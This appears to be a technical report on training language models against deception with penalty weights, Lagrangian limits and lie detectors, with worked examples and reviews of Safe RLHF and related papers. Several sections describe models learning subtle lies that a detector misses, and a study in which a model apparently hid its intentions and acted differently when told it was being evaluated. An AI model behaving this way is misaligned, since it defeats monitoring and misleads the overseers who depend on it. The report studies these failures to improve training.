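A KL penalty removes the ties, so each weight on the deception penalty has exactly one best policy. Suppose two different policies tied for the highest total reward. A half-and-half mixture of them would have the average of their task rewards and deception rates, but its KL divergence from the reference model would be lower than the average of theirs. The mixture would then have a higher total reward than either policy, so neither could have been the best.

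Lu, Herman and Yu proved this more generally for rewards with a suitably curved added term, and showed that nearby weights then lead to nearby outcomes. Their method, which used a bonus for randomness (entropy), outperformed earlier algorithms with linear weights on four simulated robot tasks, although too large a bonus reduced performance. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) obtain a unique solution for each weight with a KL penalty like the one that language-model developers use.

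How useful this is depends on β. For the honest and lying policies in the example and a reference model that lies 5% of the time, the earlier formula for the log-odds of lying gives the penalty weight that produces a 40% lying rate. It also gives the lying rate that results if the developer misses that weight by 0.01.

| KL coefficient (β) | λ for 40% lying | Lying rate if λ is 0.01 too low | Lying rate if λ is 0.01 too high |
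|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.246 | 42% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.475 | 64% | 20% |
| 0.001 | 0.497 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

At β = 0.001, the value used in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining experiments, the right penalty weight exists, but a developer would have almost no chance of finding it. A larger β makes the compromise easier to reach but also restricts everything else the model can learn.

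### Chebyshev scalarization

Another option is to replace the weighted sum. Chebyshev scalarization (also spelled Tchebycheff) starts from the best achievable value of each objective, here a reward of 1 and a deception rate of 0. It then minimizes the worst weighted shortfall:

the larger of w × (1 − task reward) and (1 − w) × deception rate

With w = 0.5, the three policies score 0.25 for honesty, 0.20 for hedging and 0.50 for lying. This method selects the policy with the lowest score, which is hedging for any w between about 0.44 and 0.74. If the model can mix honesty and lying, a w of about 0.57 selects only the 40% mixture. Qiu and colleagues proved that Chebyshev weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, whether or not policies can randomize.

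In practice the method has performed much less well. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested it on a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. The frontier has ten solutions and curves inward, so a weighted sum should find only the two extremes. With 11 settings of the weights, linear scalarization found those two and Chebyshev scalarization found only three. Pareto Q-learning, which tracks many non-dominated options instead of combining the objectives, found nine.

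In a second game with three objectives, linear scalarization did better than Chebyshev, with a hypervolume of 71 compared with 49. Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible outcomes a method's solutions match or beat. Shah and Jeewa couldn't run Pareto Q-learning on this game because it stores values for every combination of situation and action. For the same reason, it can't be used for a language model.

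Nonlinear scores are difficult to use partly because many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that nonlinear scores don't add up this way. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024) kept linear weights for this reason in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, relying on the proof that the tradeoff curve has no inward dents when policies can randomize.

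A language model that gets one reward per answer avoids the problem of adding rewards over time, but it has a similar problem with averages. If the developer sets w to 0.57 and applies the Chebyshev formula to each answer separately, an honest answer scores about 0.29 and a lie about 0.43. Lower scores are better, so the best policy is always honest, and the developer again can't reach the 40% mixture. To reach it, the developer has to apply the formula to averages over many answers. Qiu and colleagues do this with a second set of weights, which they update during training to put more weight on the objective with the larger weighted shortfall.

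### Weights that change during training

Several recent methods for language models also adjust the weights during training. Most are designed to reach a better frontier, whereas the Lagrangian methods in the next section are designed to meet a deception limit that the developer chooses.

Lu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Their first method raises the weight of an objective when its gradient is large and aligns with the gradients of the others. With GRPO, this method matched the best fixed weights on accuracy, at 83.6%, and its answers were 22% to 25% shorter and slightly clearer. Their second method keeps the developer's weights but enlarges the whole reward when a new version of the model extends the frontier. Its results were mixed, and with equal starting weights it reduced accuracy under two of the three training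 algorithms.

The gains were limited when the objectives conflicted. In two other models, shorter answers were less accurate, and changing the weights helped little. A task that rewards lying has this kind of conflict built into it.

The gradient-based rule could even work against the developer there. In the example with only honest answers and lies, the gradients for reward and honesty are exactly opposite. The rule then shifts weight toward honesty if a lie gains less than 1 point and toward reward if it gains more, so the outcome depends on the units of the reward and not on the developer's preference. Lu, Wang and colleagues also left out the KL penalty when they used this rule, which removes the protection against ties.

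*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) introduces PAMA, a method that recalculates the weights at each update. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA reaches a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective at once. This guarantee does little to prevent lying, because any move toward honesty in the example lowers the reward. Always lying is therefore a Pareto stationary point, as are full honesty and every mixture in between.

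PAMA also ignores negative advantages, so it never directly makes a bad answer less likely. A penalized lie would become rarer only as training reinforced other answers.

He and Maghsudi report that PAMA outperformed fixed weights when they trained GPT-2 to write longer and more positive film reviews. But this advantage didn't carry over to mathematics, a harder task, when Lu, Wang and colleagues tried PAMA there. Accuracy was only 34% to 38%, compared with 76% to 84% for fixed weights. They had to write their own version because the original code wasn't public, so the low accuracy may be partly due to their implementation.

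Some evidence also suggests that the problem is sometimes the point in training at which the weights are applied, rather than the use of fixed weights. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, found that the gradients of different objectives opposed each other in 36% to 53% of training steps on simulated control tasks. Combining the objectives early canceled 60% to 65% of the learning signal. Their method limits the size of each objective's update separately before applying fixed linear weights. They report better frontiers than earlier methods achieved, which suggests that poor optimization causes some of the failures that researchers attribute to linear scalarization.

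### Spacing the weights along the frontier

A developer who keeps fixed weights still has to choose which ones to try, and evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced outcomes. With β = 0.01 in the example above, weights of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all produce a model that lies more than 99.9% of the time, while 0.5 produces one that lies 5% of the time. To get lying rates of 80%, 60%, 40% and 20%, the developer needs weights of about 0.457, 0.467, 0.475 and 0.484.

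SURF, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, finds such weights by trial. It first trains a model at each of several evenly spaced weights and measures the distance between neighboring outcomes. It then moves the weights closer together where the outcome changes fastest, continues training from the existing models and repeats the process.

Jiang and colleagues tested SURF by training the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B to summarize Reddit posts, with one reward for summary quality, another for factual faithfulness, and β fixed at 0.05. With evenly spaced weights, the standard deviation of the gaps between neighboring outcomes was 65% of the average gap. SURF reduced this to 30%. It also raised hypervolume by 7%, but that gain is less certain because it was smaller than the variation between test batches.

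Of these experiments, the summarization one came closest to testing honesty, since an unfaithful summary can lead its reader to believe something that the original post contradicts. But it had no lie detector, and its results didn't include how often the summaries were false. The other experiments used games, simulated robots, mathematics, database code, or rewards for qualities such as humor and harmlessness.

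## What changes when the developer sets a limit on deception instead of a weight?

A developer who sets a limit chooses how much flagged deception to tolerate, and the training algorithm adjusts the penalty weight λ, raising it while the model exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise. If training includes a KL penalty, it should end at the same policy that one particular fixed weight would have produced, so the main benefit of a limit is that the developer doesn't have to search for that weight. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

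### The constrained problem and the update for λ

Let the cost of an output be 1 if the detector flags it and 0 if not, so the average cost is the flagged rate. The developer chooses a deception limit b and looks for the policy with

the highest value of (average task reward − β × KL divergence), subject to flagged rate ≤ b

This is a constrained reinforcement learning problem. The usual way to solve it is to form the Lagrangian, which moves the limit into the objective:

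L = average task reward − β × KL divergence − λ × (flagged rate − b)

Training changes the model's parameters to raise L and changes λ to lower it, without letting λ fall below zero. Raising λ lowers L only when the flagged rate is above b, so the update is

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (flagged rate − b))

where η is a step size. The term λb is the same for every policy. At any given moment, the model is therefore training on the familiar reward, the task reward minus λ for each flag.

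In the earlier example, G = 1, c(q − f) = 0.5, β = 0.1 and the reference model lies in 5% of its answers. If the developer wants to keep the true lying rate at or below 10%, the limit is b = 5%, because the detector flags half of all lies and raises no false alarms. The table starts at λ = 1 with η = 0.5 and assumes the model reaches its best policy between updates.

| Updates so far | λ | Lying rate | Flagged rate |
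|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 89% | 44% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 75% | 37% |
| 2 | 1.36 | 57% | 28% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 27% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 16% | 8% |
| Final state | 1.85 | 10% | 5% |

### The fixed weight behind each limit

The final λ, 1.85, is the weight that the log-odds formula gave earlier for a 10% lying rate. A run with λ fixed at 1.85 from the start would therefore have the same best policy.

Chittepu and colleagues prove this for any bounded reward and cost, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. The dual function, which gives the highest value L can reach at each λ, is convex in λ, and its slope is the limit minus the average cost of the best policy at that λ. The search over all possible policies therefore becomes a search for one number, the λ at which the average cost equals the limit.

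Because the lying rate never rises as λ increases, the developer can find the λ that matches the limit by repeatedly halving a range. In the example, the range starts as 0 to 4, and trials at 2, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875 give lying rates of 5%, 89%, 39%, 16% and 9%. The matching λ must therefore be between 1.75 and 1.875.

The trials don't require training, because Chittepu and colleagues estimate the dual function from the reference model's answers to a small set of prompts. They use the resulting λ to steer a frozen model's outputs, but a developer could also use it as a starting value for training. Such an estimate could miss rare lies. If the reference model tells a lie that increases reward once in 1,000 answers, there is a 94% chance that 64 answers to a prompt will contain no such lie, and the estimated λ may be too low.

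A limit is most useful when the gain from lying changes. If G rises from 1 to 1.2 in the example, the update raises λ to 2.25 and lying stays at 10%. With λ fixed at 1.85, lying would rise to 45%. But if the model finds lies that the detector misses, the same update can weaken the penalty for lying, because fewer flags cause λ to fall.

The final λ, which economists call a shadow price, also measures how much the best achievable objective would rise if the developer loosened the limit slightly. Allowing one more percentage point of flagged outputs would raise it by about 0.0185, or λ times 0.01.

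### How Safe RLHF adjusts the weight

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to the training of language models on human feedback. They set a limit on harmful content rather than on lying. Their 14 categories of harm include misinformation about ethics, laws and safety, but they did not check whether answers contradicted what the model had been told.

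In the method's first step, crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, then ranked the answers to each prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on helpfulness (69% of the time) and harmlessness (67%) than on a single overall preference (62%).

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so that harmful answers would tend to score above zero and safe ones below it. Because the cost is a graded score, its average doesn't measure how often answers are harmful.

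They first wanted every possible answer to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first of three training rounds and a stricter −3 in the other two. A moving average of recent costs reduced the noise from individual batches. The update for λ was

new λ = old λ × exp(α × old λ × (average cost − limit))

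with a step size α of 0.01 in the first round and 0.04 later. The exponential keeps λ positive, but it also makes the response slow when λ is small. If the average cost is 2 above the limit and α is 0.04, a λ of 1 rises to 1.083, while a λ of 0.1 rises only to 0.1008. After a long period of good behavior, the penalty may therefore take many steps to recover.

The KL penalty receives unusual treatment. The training program subtracts half of it from the reward, adds the other half to the cost, and divides the combined signal by 1 + λ:

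[reward − (β/2) × KL − λ × (cost + (β/2) × KL)] / (1 + λ)

= (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ) − (β/2) × KL

The division stops the updates from growing as λ grows. It also strengthens the KL penalty relative to the task reward. Multiplying through by 1 + λ gives a KL coefficient of (β/2)(1 + λ), which equals β when λ is 1 and rises with λ. In the lying example, the 10% limit would then give λ = 1.79 and an effective KL coefficient of 0.14. To reproduce that policy with a fixed weight, a developer would have to match both numbers.

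The researchers trained the policy with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update and uses a second network to estimate the baseline. According to human labels, the share of harmful answers to the test prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45% after three rounds. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains can't be credited to the λ update alone, because each round also used new preference data, and from the second round on the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful answers.

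### Why λ can oscillate

Without a KL penalty, the example has no fixed weight at which the model reliably lies 10% of the time. Leaving out the honest answer's reward, which doesn't change, the Lagrangian is

L = 0.1 − 0.5 × (p − 0.1) × (λ − 2)

where p is the lying rate. If λ is below 2, the best policy always lies. The flagged rate is then 50%, so the next update raises λ by 0.45η. Once λ passes 2, the best policy never lies, and each update lowers λ by 0.05η. The run settles into a cycle with one lying step for every nine honest steps. The average lying rate over the cycle is exactly 10%, but no single model in it lies 10% of the time. A developer who stops at the wrong step gets a model that always lies.

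Real training changes the model gradually, so the lying rate and λ circle the point p = 0.1, λ = 2. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) shows that the circles can widen. In the simplest case, where the objective is the product of two numbers, each simultaneous update of the two numbers multiplies the squared distance from the solution by 1 + (step size)². At a step size of 0.1, the distance doubles in about 140 steps.

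A KL penalty dampens this motion only if the step size η is small enough. In the example, the flagged rate falls by p(1 − p)[c(q − f)]² / β for each unit of λ. If η times this slope is greater than 2, each correction overshoots by more than the error it was correcting. Developers who use a very weak KL penalty therefore need to adjust λ slowly. Near the 10% limit, η must stay below about 8.9 at β = 0.1, 0.89 at β = 0.01 and 0.09 at β = 0.001.

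Li, Ju and Shroff illustrate the problem with two possible answers. One earns a reward of 1 but may appear at most 30% of the time, and the other earns nothing. The reference model already gives the first answer 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference model itself. With β = 0.05 and a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and λ, the standard method kept oscillating around this solution. A linear approximation suggests that the large steps caused the oscillation and that the method would have settled with both step sizes below about 0.24.

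Their remedy, an optimistic update, replaces the current violation of the limit with twice the current violation minus the previous one. If the flagged rate is 0.3 above the limit at one step and 0.2 above it at the next, the standard update uses 0.2 and the optimistic one uses 0.1, so the increase in λ slows before the model overshoots. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that with this update the final policy, and not only the average over training, converges to the best one if training can set the probability of every answer freely. For a neural network, they prove that the final policy gets close to the best one.

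Li, Ju and Shroff also compared the two updates on Alpaca-7B, using Dai and colleagues' reward and cost models. They report that the optimistic version met the limit and scored better on both helpfulness and safety. However, they deliberately chose large steps to destabilize the standard method. Their step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The experiment suggests that the optimistic update protects against a badly chosen step size, but it doesn't show that the standard update fails at ordinary settings.

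The difference between an average and a final policy also matters in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025). They first train a model with DPO on helpfulness preferences, then train another with a modified DPO objective on harmlessness preferences, adjusting λ between rounds. Their guarantee applies to a model drawn at random from all the rounds, rather than to the last one. Part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving that part takes four times as many rounds.

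### How GRPO changes the meaning of λ

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which can cancel the size of a large penalty and also makes the strength of the task reward depend on λ.

Suppose the car seller writes eight answers. Four sell the car, and the detector flags one of those four. At λ = 1, an unflagged sale has an advantage 2.07 higher than that of a failed attempt. At λ = 10, the larger penalty on the flagged answer raises the group's standard deviation, and the difference shrinks to 0.32. Raising λ therefore weakens the incentive to sell cars honestly in this group, but not in groups without a flagged answer.

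*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this effect and proposes a different order of operations. The method normalizes the task reward and each cost separately within the group, then combines them using the current weights. The weights add up to 1, so raising one still reduces the others, but the reduction no longer depends on which answers are in the group.

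They compared the two orders in a small grid world, a driving benchmark and a set of school mathematics problems. In the driving task, the algorithm limited collisions and other violations to 1%. In the mathematics task, the main reward was for brevity, and correctness was one of the constraints.

| Task | Measure | Combine, then normalize | Normalize, then combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, real scenes | Overall score | 0.743 | 0.774 |
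| Driving, synthetic scenes | Overall score | 0.436 | 0.516 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion parameters | Correct answers | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| Mathematics, 3 billion parameters | Correct answers | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | Correct answers | 73.1% | 88.7% |

The problem is clearest in the largest mathematics model. When the program combined the signals before normalizing them, answers averaged 120 tokens (word fragments) and correctness suffered. With separate normalization, answers averaged 257 tokens and were correct much more often. In the driving task with combined signals, the weight on staying within the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, yet the model still missed the target. With separate normalization, the model came closer, staying within the drivable area in 92.8% of real scenes against a target of 99%.

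Separate normalization also distorts the penalty. In units of task reward, the penalty for a flag becomes λ times the standard deviation of the reward, divided by the standard deviation of the flags. This is about 1.5λ in the group with one flag in eight answers, and it would be λ if four of the answers had flags. A flag is therefore penalized more where flags are rare. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. A steady distortion matters less with a limit than with a fixed weight, because λ keeps changing until the flagged rate reaches the limit.

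### A fixed penalty that starts at the limit

A developer can also enforce a limit without adjusting λ. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, keep the weight fixed but apply the penalty only to the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. For flagged deception, the objective would be

average task reward − λ × max(0, flagged rate − b)

Penalizing only the lying above a 10% limit removes the all-or-nothing behavior in the example without a KL penalty. Below the limit, more lying raises the objective without a penalty. Above it, each further lie gains 1 and loses 0.5λ on average, a net loss for any λ above 2. The best policy therefore lies exactly 10% of the time whether λ is 3 or 300. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the same is true for any λ above 1.85. The developer only needs to make the weight large enough, but if it is too small, the model still exceeds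 the limit. With the same KL penalty and λ = 1.5, it would lie in 39% of answers.

Pandit and colleagues prove a version of this that doesn't require knowing the break-even weight, for rewards between 0 and some maximum. The best policy that obeys the limit incurs no penalty, so a policy that breaks the limit can only score higher if its extra reward exceeds its penalty. That extra reward is at most the maximum reward, so the violation can't exceed the maximum reward divided by λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 100 guarantees that the flagged rate is at most one percentage point over the limit. The bound is cautious, since any λ above 2 was enough in the example.

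Training is difficult because the full penalty applies just above the limit and no penalty applies just below it. At λ = 10, the penalty would have to be active in about 18% of updates to produce the average weight of 1.85 that holds lying at 10%. The program also has to estimate which side of the limit the model is on. With 512 checked answers and a flagged rate of 5%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so near the limit the estimate will often put the model on the wrong side. An adjustable λ applies the same average penalty more smoothly over time.

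Pandit and colleagues object that the Lagrangian method guarantees the limit only on average over training. That is correct for the oscillating case without a KL penalty. But their own training objective includes a KL penalty, and with that penalty a single fixed λ can meet the limit.

### Do adaptive weights outperform fixed ones?

The main evidence for adaptive weights comes from Dai and colleagues, who compared the first round of Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less overemphasized helpfulness, and weights of 5 or more overemphasized harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but they still produced smaller improvements than Safe RLHF in GPT-4 evaluations.

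This result is surprising if both methods reach their best policies, because some fixed weight should then match the adaptive run. The right weight may have fallen between the values tested. The rising KL coefficient in Safe RLHF may also have helped the adaptive run, or a changing λ may have led to better policies within a limited number of steps. A more direct test would train again with λ fixed at the adaptive run's final value, keeping the KL penalty the same.

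Girgis and colleagues also found an advantage for limits in the driving task. With separate normalization, fixed weights gave overall scores of 0.490 and 0.623 on real scenes, both below the model's score of 0.651 before reinforcement learning. The constrained version reached 0.774. They tried only two sets of fixed weights, one equal and one chosen by hand, so the result shows that good weights are hard to guess, but they may still exist.

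The results of Du and colleagues are harder to interpret. They tried fixed weights from 1 to 4 and an adaptive version that started from the model with λ = 2. The next table gives the adaptive version's average scores at four cost limits. Higher is better for both scores.

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
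| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Raising the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 increased helpfulness by 5.7 points, about 40% of the change across the whole table. Once λ has settled, a 0.005 change in the limit should change the average cost by an equally small amount. These runs lasted only 20 steps, so λ had probably not settled. The evaluation also used a different cost model from the one used to update λ, so the limit is hard to compare with the final scores.

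Du and colleagues report that the adaptive version clearly improved on the fixed weight of 2. But with a fixed weight of 3, they also report scores of 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, both far better than the adaptive version's scores at their chosen limit of 1.495. These figures are too inconsistent to rank the two approaches, but they show that setting a limit can require as much tuning as setting a weight.

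Pandit and colleagues tested the penalty that starts at the limit by having people compare their model's answers to 1,172 prompts with those from Safe RLHF. Their model had a win rate of 54% for helpfulness and 59% for harmlessness. But they had also replaced the old cost model, which they found reacted to words such as "lock picking" in harmless answers. Of 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the old cost model classified 94 as safe and the new one classified 786, of which human experts confirmed 714. The better cost model could explain the whole improvement, so the comparison is weak evidence about the form of the penalty.

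### Limits on deception itself

The studies above set limits on harm, driving errors or wrong answers, but work on deception has more often used a penalty without a limit. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), for example, the model receives one reward at the end of a conversation, combining task success with a penalty for deception. The monitor game described earlier adjusts its weight automatically when task rewards have no upper limit.

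*Mitigating Deceptive Alignment via Self-Monitoring* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a Lagrangian limit on deception. Ji and colleagues train a model to write its reasoning, then a comment on whether that reasoning is deceptive or unsafe, and then its answer. During reinforcement learning, the comment determines a deception score, which is negative if the reasoning is flagged as deceptive and 0 otherwise. The algorithm maximizes the ordinary reward while requiring the deception score to be at least 0.

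This amounts to a limit of zero flagged deception. The average score can never be above 0, so a standard update can raise λ but never lower it. With a KL penalty, no finite λ can reach the limit, because the best policy keeps some probability on every answer the reference model might give. In the lying example, λ must rise by about 0.46 for each tenfold reduction in the lying rate, with no upper bound. The method therefore works more like a penalty that grows over training than like a balance between reward and a tolerated rate of deception.

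Ji and colleagues tested this approach on Gemma-3-12B-IT for 150 steps. The reward favored helpfulness alone, even on harmful questions, which conflicted with the model's earlier safety training. Some prompts told the model it was being evaluated before release, and others told it that it was already in use. They measured how often the model's reasoning was deceptive and how much its performance differed between the two situations.

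When only the answers affected the reward, deceptive reasoning and the performance gap both increased. Penalizing deceptive reasoning with an outside language model made it rarer, but the gap kept widening, which suggests that the model was hiding its intentions. When the model's own comments served as the cost, deceptive reasoning became rarer and the gap stayed smaller. Ji and colleagues updated the part that writes the comments once every 15 steps so that the model couldn't learn to approve its own reasoning.

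Ji and colleagues also report a 43.8% reduction in deceptive behavior, but that figure comes from supervised fine-tuning, not the constrained training. Their reinforcement learning experiment compares monitors but doesn't compare an adaptive λ with a fixed one or try different limits, so it can't show whether the limit itself made the model more honest.

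## How should the limit be chosen, and what does meeting it guarantee?

Limiting flagged outputs to 5% doesn't guarantee that lies stay below 5% of outputs, because the training program can count only flags, and the detector misses some lies and flags some honest answers. Calculations below without a named source are original to this report.

### From flagged lies to actual lies

Suppose the developer checks every output and the model lies in a share p of them. The detector flags a share q of the lies and a share f of the honest answers, so

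flagged rate = qp + f(1 − p)

If this must not exceed b, and q is greater than f, then

p ≤ (b − f) / (q − f)

With random checks, the same formula applies to the flagged rate among checked outputs.

The table uses b = 5% and f = 2%. The last column gives the penalty weight at which training settles if G = 1, β = 0.1 and the reference model lies in 5% of its answers.

| Detection rate (q) | Highest lying rate within the limit | Final λ |
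|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.8% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 10.7% | 3.3 |
| 10% | 37.5% | 9.5 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 |

As the detector weakens, λ at first rises, but only enough to hold the flagged rate at 5%, so the true lying rate grows almost tenfold between the first row and the third. Once q falls to 5%, a model that always lies meets the limit, and the update lowers λ to zero.

A developer can choose b by deciding what lying rate is tolerable and calculating the flagged rate it would produce. For 1% lying with q = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the limit is 2.8%, and about 70% of the flags at that limit are false alarms. An honest model would have a flagged rate of 2%. With 512 checked answers, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a single batch can barely distinguish an honest model from one that lies 1% of the time. The developer has to average over many batches, which makes λ slower to respond.

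### Why λ can fall while lying spreads

The table assumes that the detector catches every lie equally often. Suppose instead that the model can tell an ordinary lie, which the detector flags 80% of the time, or a subtle one, which it flags 4% of the time. Either lie raises the task reward by 1. The reference model tells the ordinary lie in 4.9% of answers and the subtle one in 0.1%.

| | Before training finds the subtle lie | After |
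|---|---|---|
| Lying rate | 3.8% | 95% |
| Flagged rate | 5% | 5% |
| λ | 1.31 | 1.06 |

When the model switches to telling mostly the subtle lie, the flagged rate drops to about 4.1%. The update then lowers λ until enough ordinary lies return to bring the flagged rate back to 5%. The model appears to need a smaller penalty to stay within its limit. Holding λ at 1.31 wouldn't help, because the model would still lie in about 95% of answers.

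Methods that limit answer length do not have this problem. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained models to keep their average answer within a token budget. When the average stays within the budget, λ falls to zero and training continues on the task reward alone. This is safe because a program can count tokens exactly. A lie detector can miss lies, so when the limit is on deception, a falling λ is a reason to look for lies the detector missed.

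### Limits that an honest model can't meet

If b is below f, even a completely honest model exceeds the limit. With f = 2%, b = 1% and a step size of 0.5, each update raises λ by 0.005, which adds up to 5 over 1,000 updates. λ keeps rising for as long as the model stays honest and keeps answering.

A limit that is too strict can teach the model to give vague non-answers or to lie. If the detector never flags non-answers, giving them to half of all prompts brings the flagged rate down to 1%. The model can also switch to lies that the detector flags less often than honest answers, and raising λ increases the penalized reward of these lies relative to honest answers.

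This can easily happen when a developer moves a detector to new data. Hollinsworth and colleagues found that some transferred detectors flagged at least 43% of truthful answers. The training method can also cause false alarms. Pandit and colleagues show, using an example with only five answers, that a cost model trained on comparisons can score a safe answer as unsafe because it is slightly more harmful than another safe answer.

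The theory behind Lagrangian methods does little to show whether a useful honest model can meet the limit. Du and colleagues assume that some policy stays strictly below the limit, and argue that this is reasonable because a model can refuse harmful questions. For deception, a model that refuses every question could satisfy the same assumption without being useful. A more direct approach is to run the detector before training on answers known to be honest, and set the limit b above the rate at which it flags them.

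A ceiling on λ keeps it from growing without bound, but the ceilings used for length and spending don't suit deception. In LACONIC, Liu and colleagues cap λ so that a correct answer that runs too long never scores below a wrong answer within the budget. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of about 4,000, the cap is about 1. For honesty, a developer would usually want the opposite ranking, with a failed honest attempt scoring above a successful lie. At λ = 1, q = 0.8 and f = 0.02, the penalty also can't deter lies that gain more than 0.78. A ceiling for deception has to be higher, and if λ reaches it, the limit may be impossible to meet.

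### Where the permitted lies go

An average limit restricts the total number of flags but not where they occur. Suppose that lying gains 0.9 on 5% of prompts and 0.2 on the rest, with q = 0.8, f = 0.02 and no KL penalty. A 5% limit allows lies in 3.8% of all answers. The best policy lies on 77% of the high-gain prompts and never on the others. At the dealership, the high-gain prompts might be the questions about failing gearboxes.

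The final λ is the reward the model would gain if the limit allowed one more flag, here 0.9 / 0.78 = 1.15. The model lies wherever the gain from lying exceeds λ(q − f). Lies that are hard to detect add fewer flags, so the limit leaves the most room for lies that greatly increase reward and that the detector usually misses.

No one has measured this concentration for lying, but length limits produce a similar pattern. Liu and colleagues chose an average limit for LACONIC so that hard problems could use more tokens. After training with the 2,000-token budget, one model averaged 3,976 tokens on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and 1,556 on the easier MATH benchmark. This flexibility is useful for length, but with lying it would mean that the model lies to some users much more often than average.

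Graded costs create another problem, because very safe answers can offset harmful ones in the average. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) compares Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost, with a method that counts only costs above zero. Late in training, about a third of the answers in each Safe RLHF batch were still unsafe, compared with a few under the other method.

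*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on average cost can still allow some answers to have high costs, even if costs can't be negative. For example, with an average limit of 0.05, almost a quarter of answers could have a cost above 0.2 if the rest have a cost of zero. A yes-or-no flag avoids this problem because its average is the share of flagged answers. The problem returns if the developer replaces flags with a score for how bad each lie is.

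### Separate limits for each domain

The simplest way to keep lies from concentrating in one domain, such as medical questions or sales, is to set a separate limit and λ for each domain. A low rate of lying in one domain then can't offset a high rate in another, though lies can still concentrate within a domain.

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) used this design in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* to keep agents within budgets for tokens, steps or calls to other software. They set a separate limit for each of six budget sizes, aiming for at most 5% of attempts at each size to exceed the budget. They warn that with a pooled limit, an agent could exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying within larger ones.

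One experiment compared a flat penalty for overspending with a combined penalty that also depended on the amount overspent. Averaged over budgets, the success rate within budget fell short of the best method's by 7.5 percentage points with the flat penalty and 2.9 with the combined one. One likely reason is that when all eight attempts at a task overspend, a flat penalty lowers every reward equally and has no effect on training. A flat penalty for deception would also have no effect if the detector flagged every answer in a group.

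Lamb and colleagues didn't test a pooled limit, so their results don't show that separate limits work better. Most of their comparisons also used a single training run. They capped λ at 1 or 0.5, depending on the method, and acknowledge that overspending can stay above 5% when λ reaches the cap.

Setting a separate limit for each domain also requires more data. If a developer divides 512 checked answers evenly among ten domains, the standard error of a 5% flagged rate rises from about 1 percentage point overall to about 3 in each domain. The detector's q and f may also differ between domains, so the same b can permit very different amounts of lying.

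A developer can also apply several limits after training, as *MultiRisk* (2025) does with thresholds on output scores. In a test with two safety limits and one on the model's uncertainty, it kept answers more helpful than an earlier method did.

### Limits on single examples and on severity

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, give every training example its own limit and λ. They fine-tuned small language models on three tasks and compared this approach with a fixed penalty and an average limit. The table gives the average constraint loss among the worst 5% of test examples. Lower is better, and each task has its own scale.

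| Task | Fixed penalty | Average limit | Limit on each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking search results | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Deciding when to use a tool | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

In the ranking task, a larger fixed penalty or a tighter average limit reduced moderate violations but left the largest ones almost unchanged. This suggests that tightening the honesty limit b may do little to reduce lying on the prompts where it is most common.

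The stricter limits didn't necessarily reduce performance. Hounie and colleagues report that on all three tasks, the stricter limits gave a better average objective than an average limit did. Their figures support this for ranking and refusals, but for tool use the average limit did slightly better, by less than the margin of error.

Limits on individual prompts would be harder to enforce in reinforcement learning on deception. With eight answers per prompt, a single flagged answer gives a rate of 12.5%, so eight answers are too few to show whether the model meets a 5% limit on that prompt. Training would also have to return to each prompt many times before its penalty weight λ settled.

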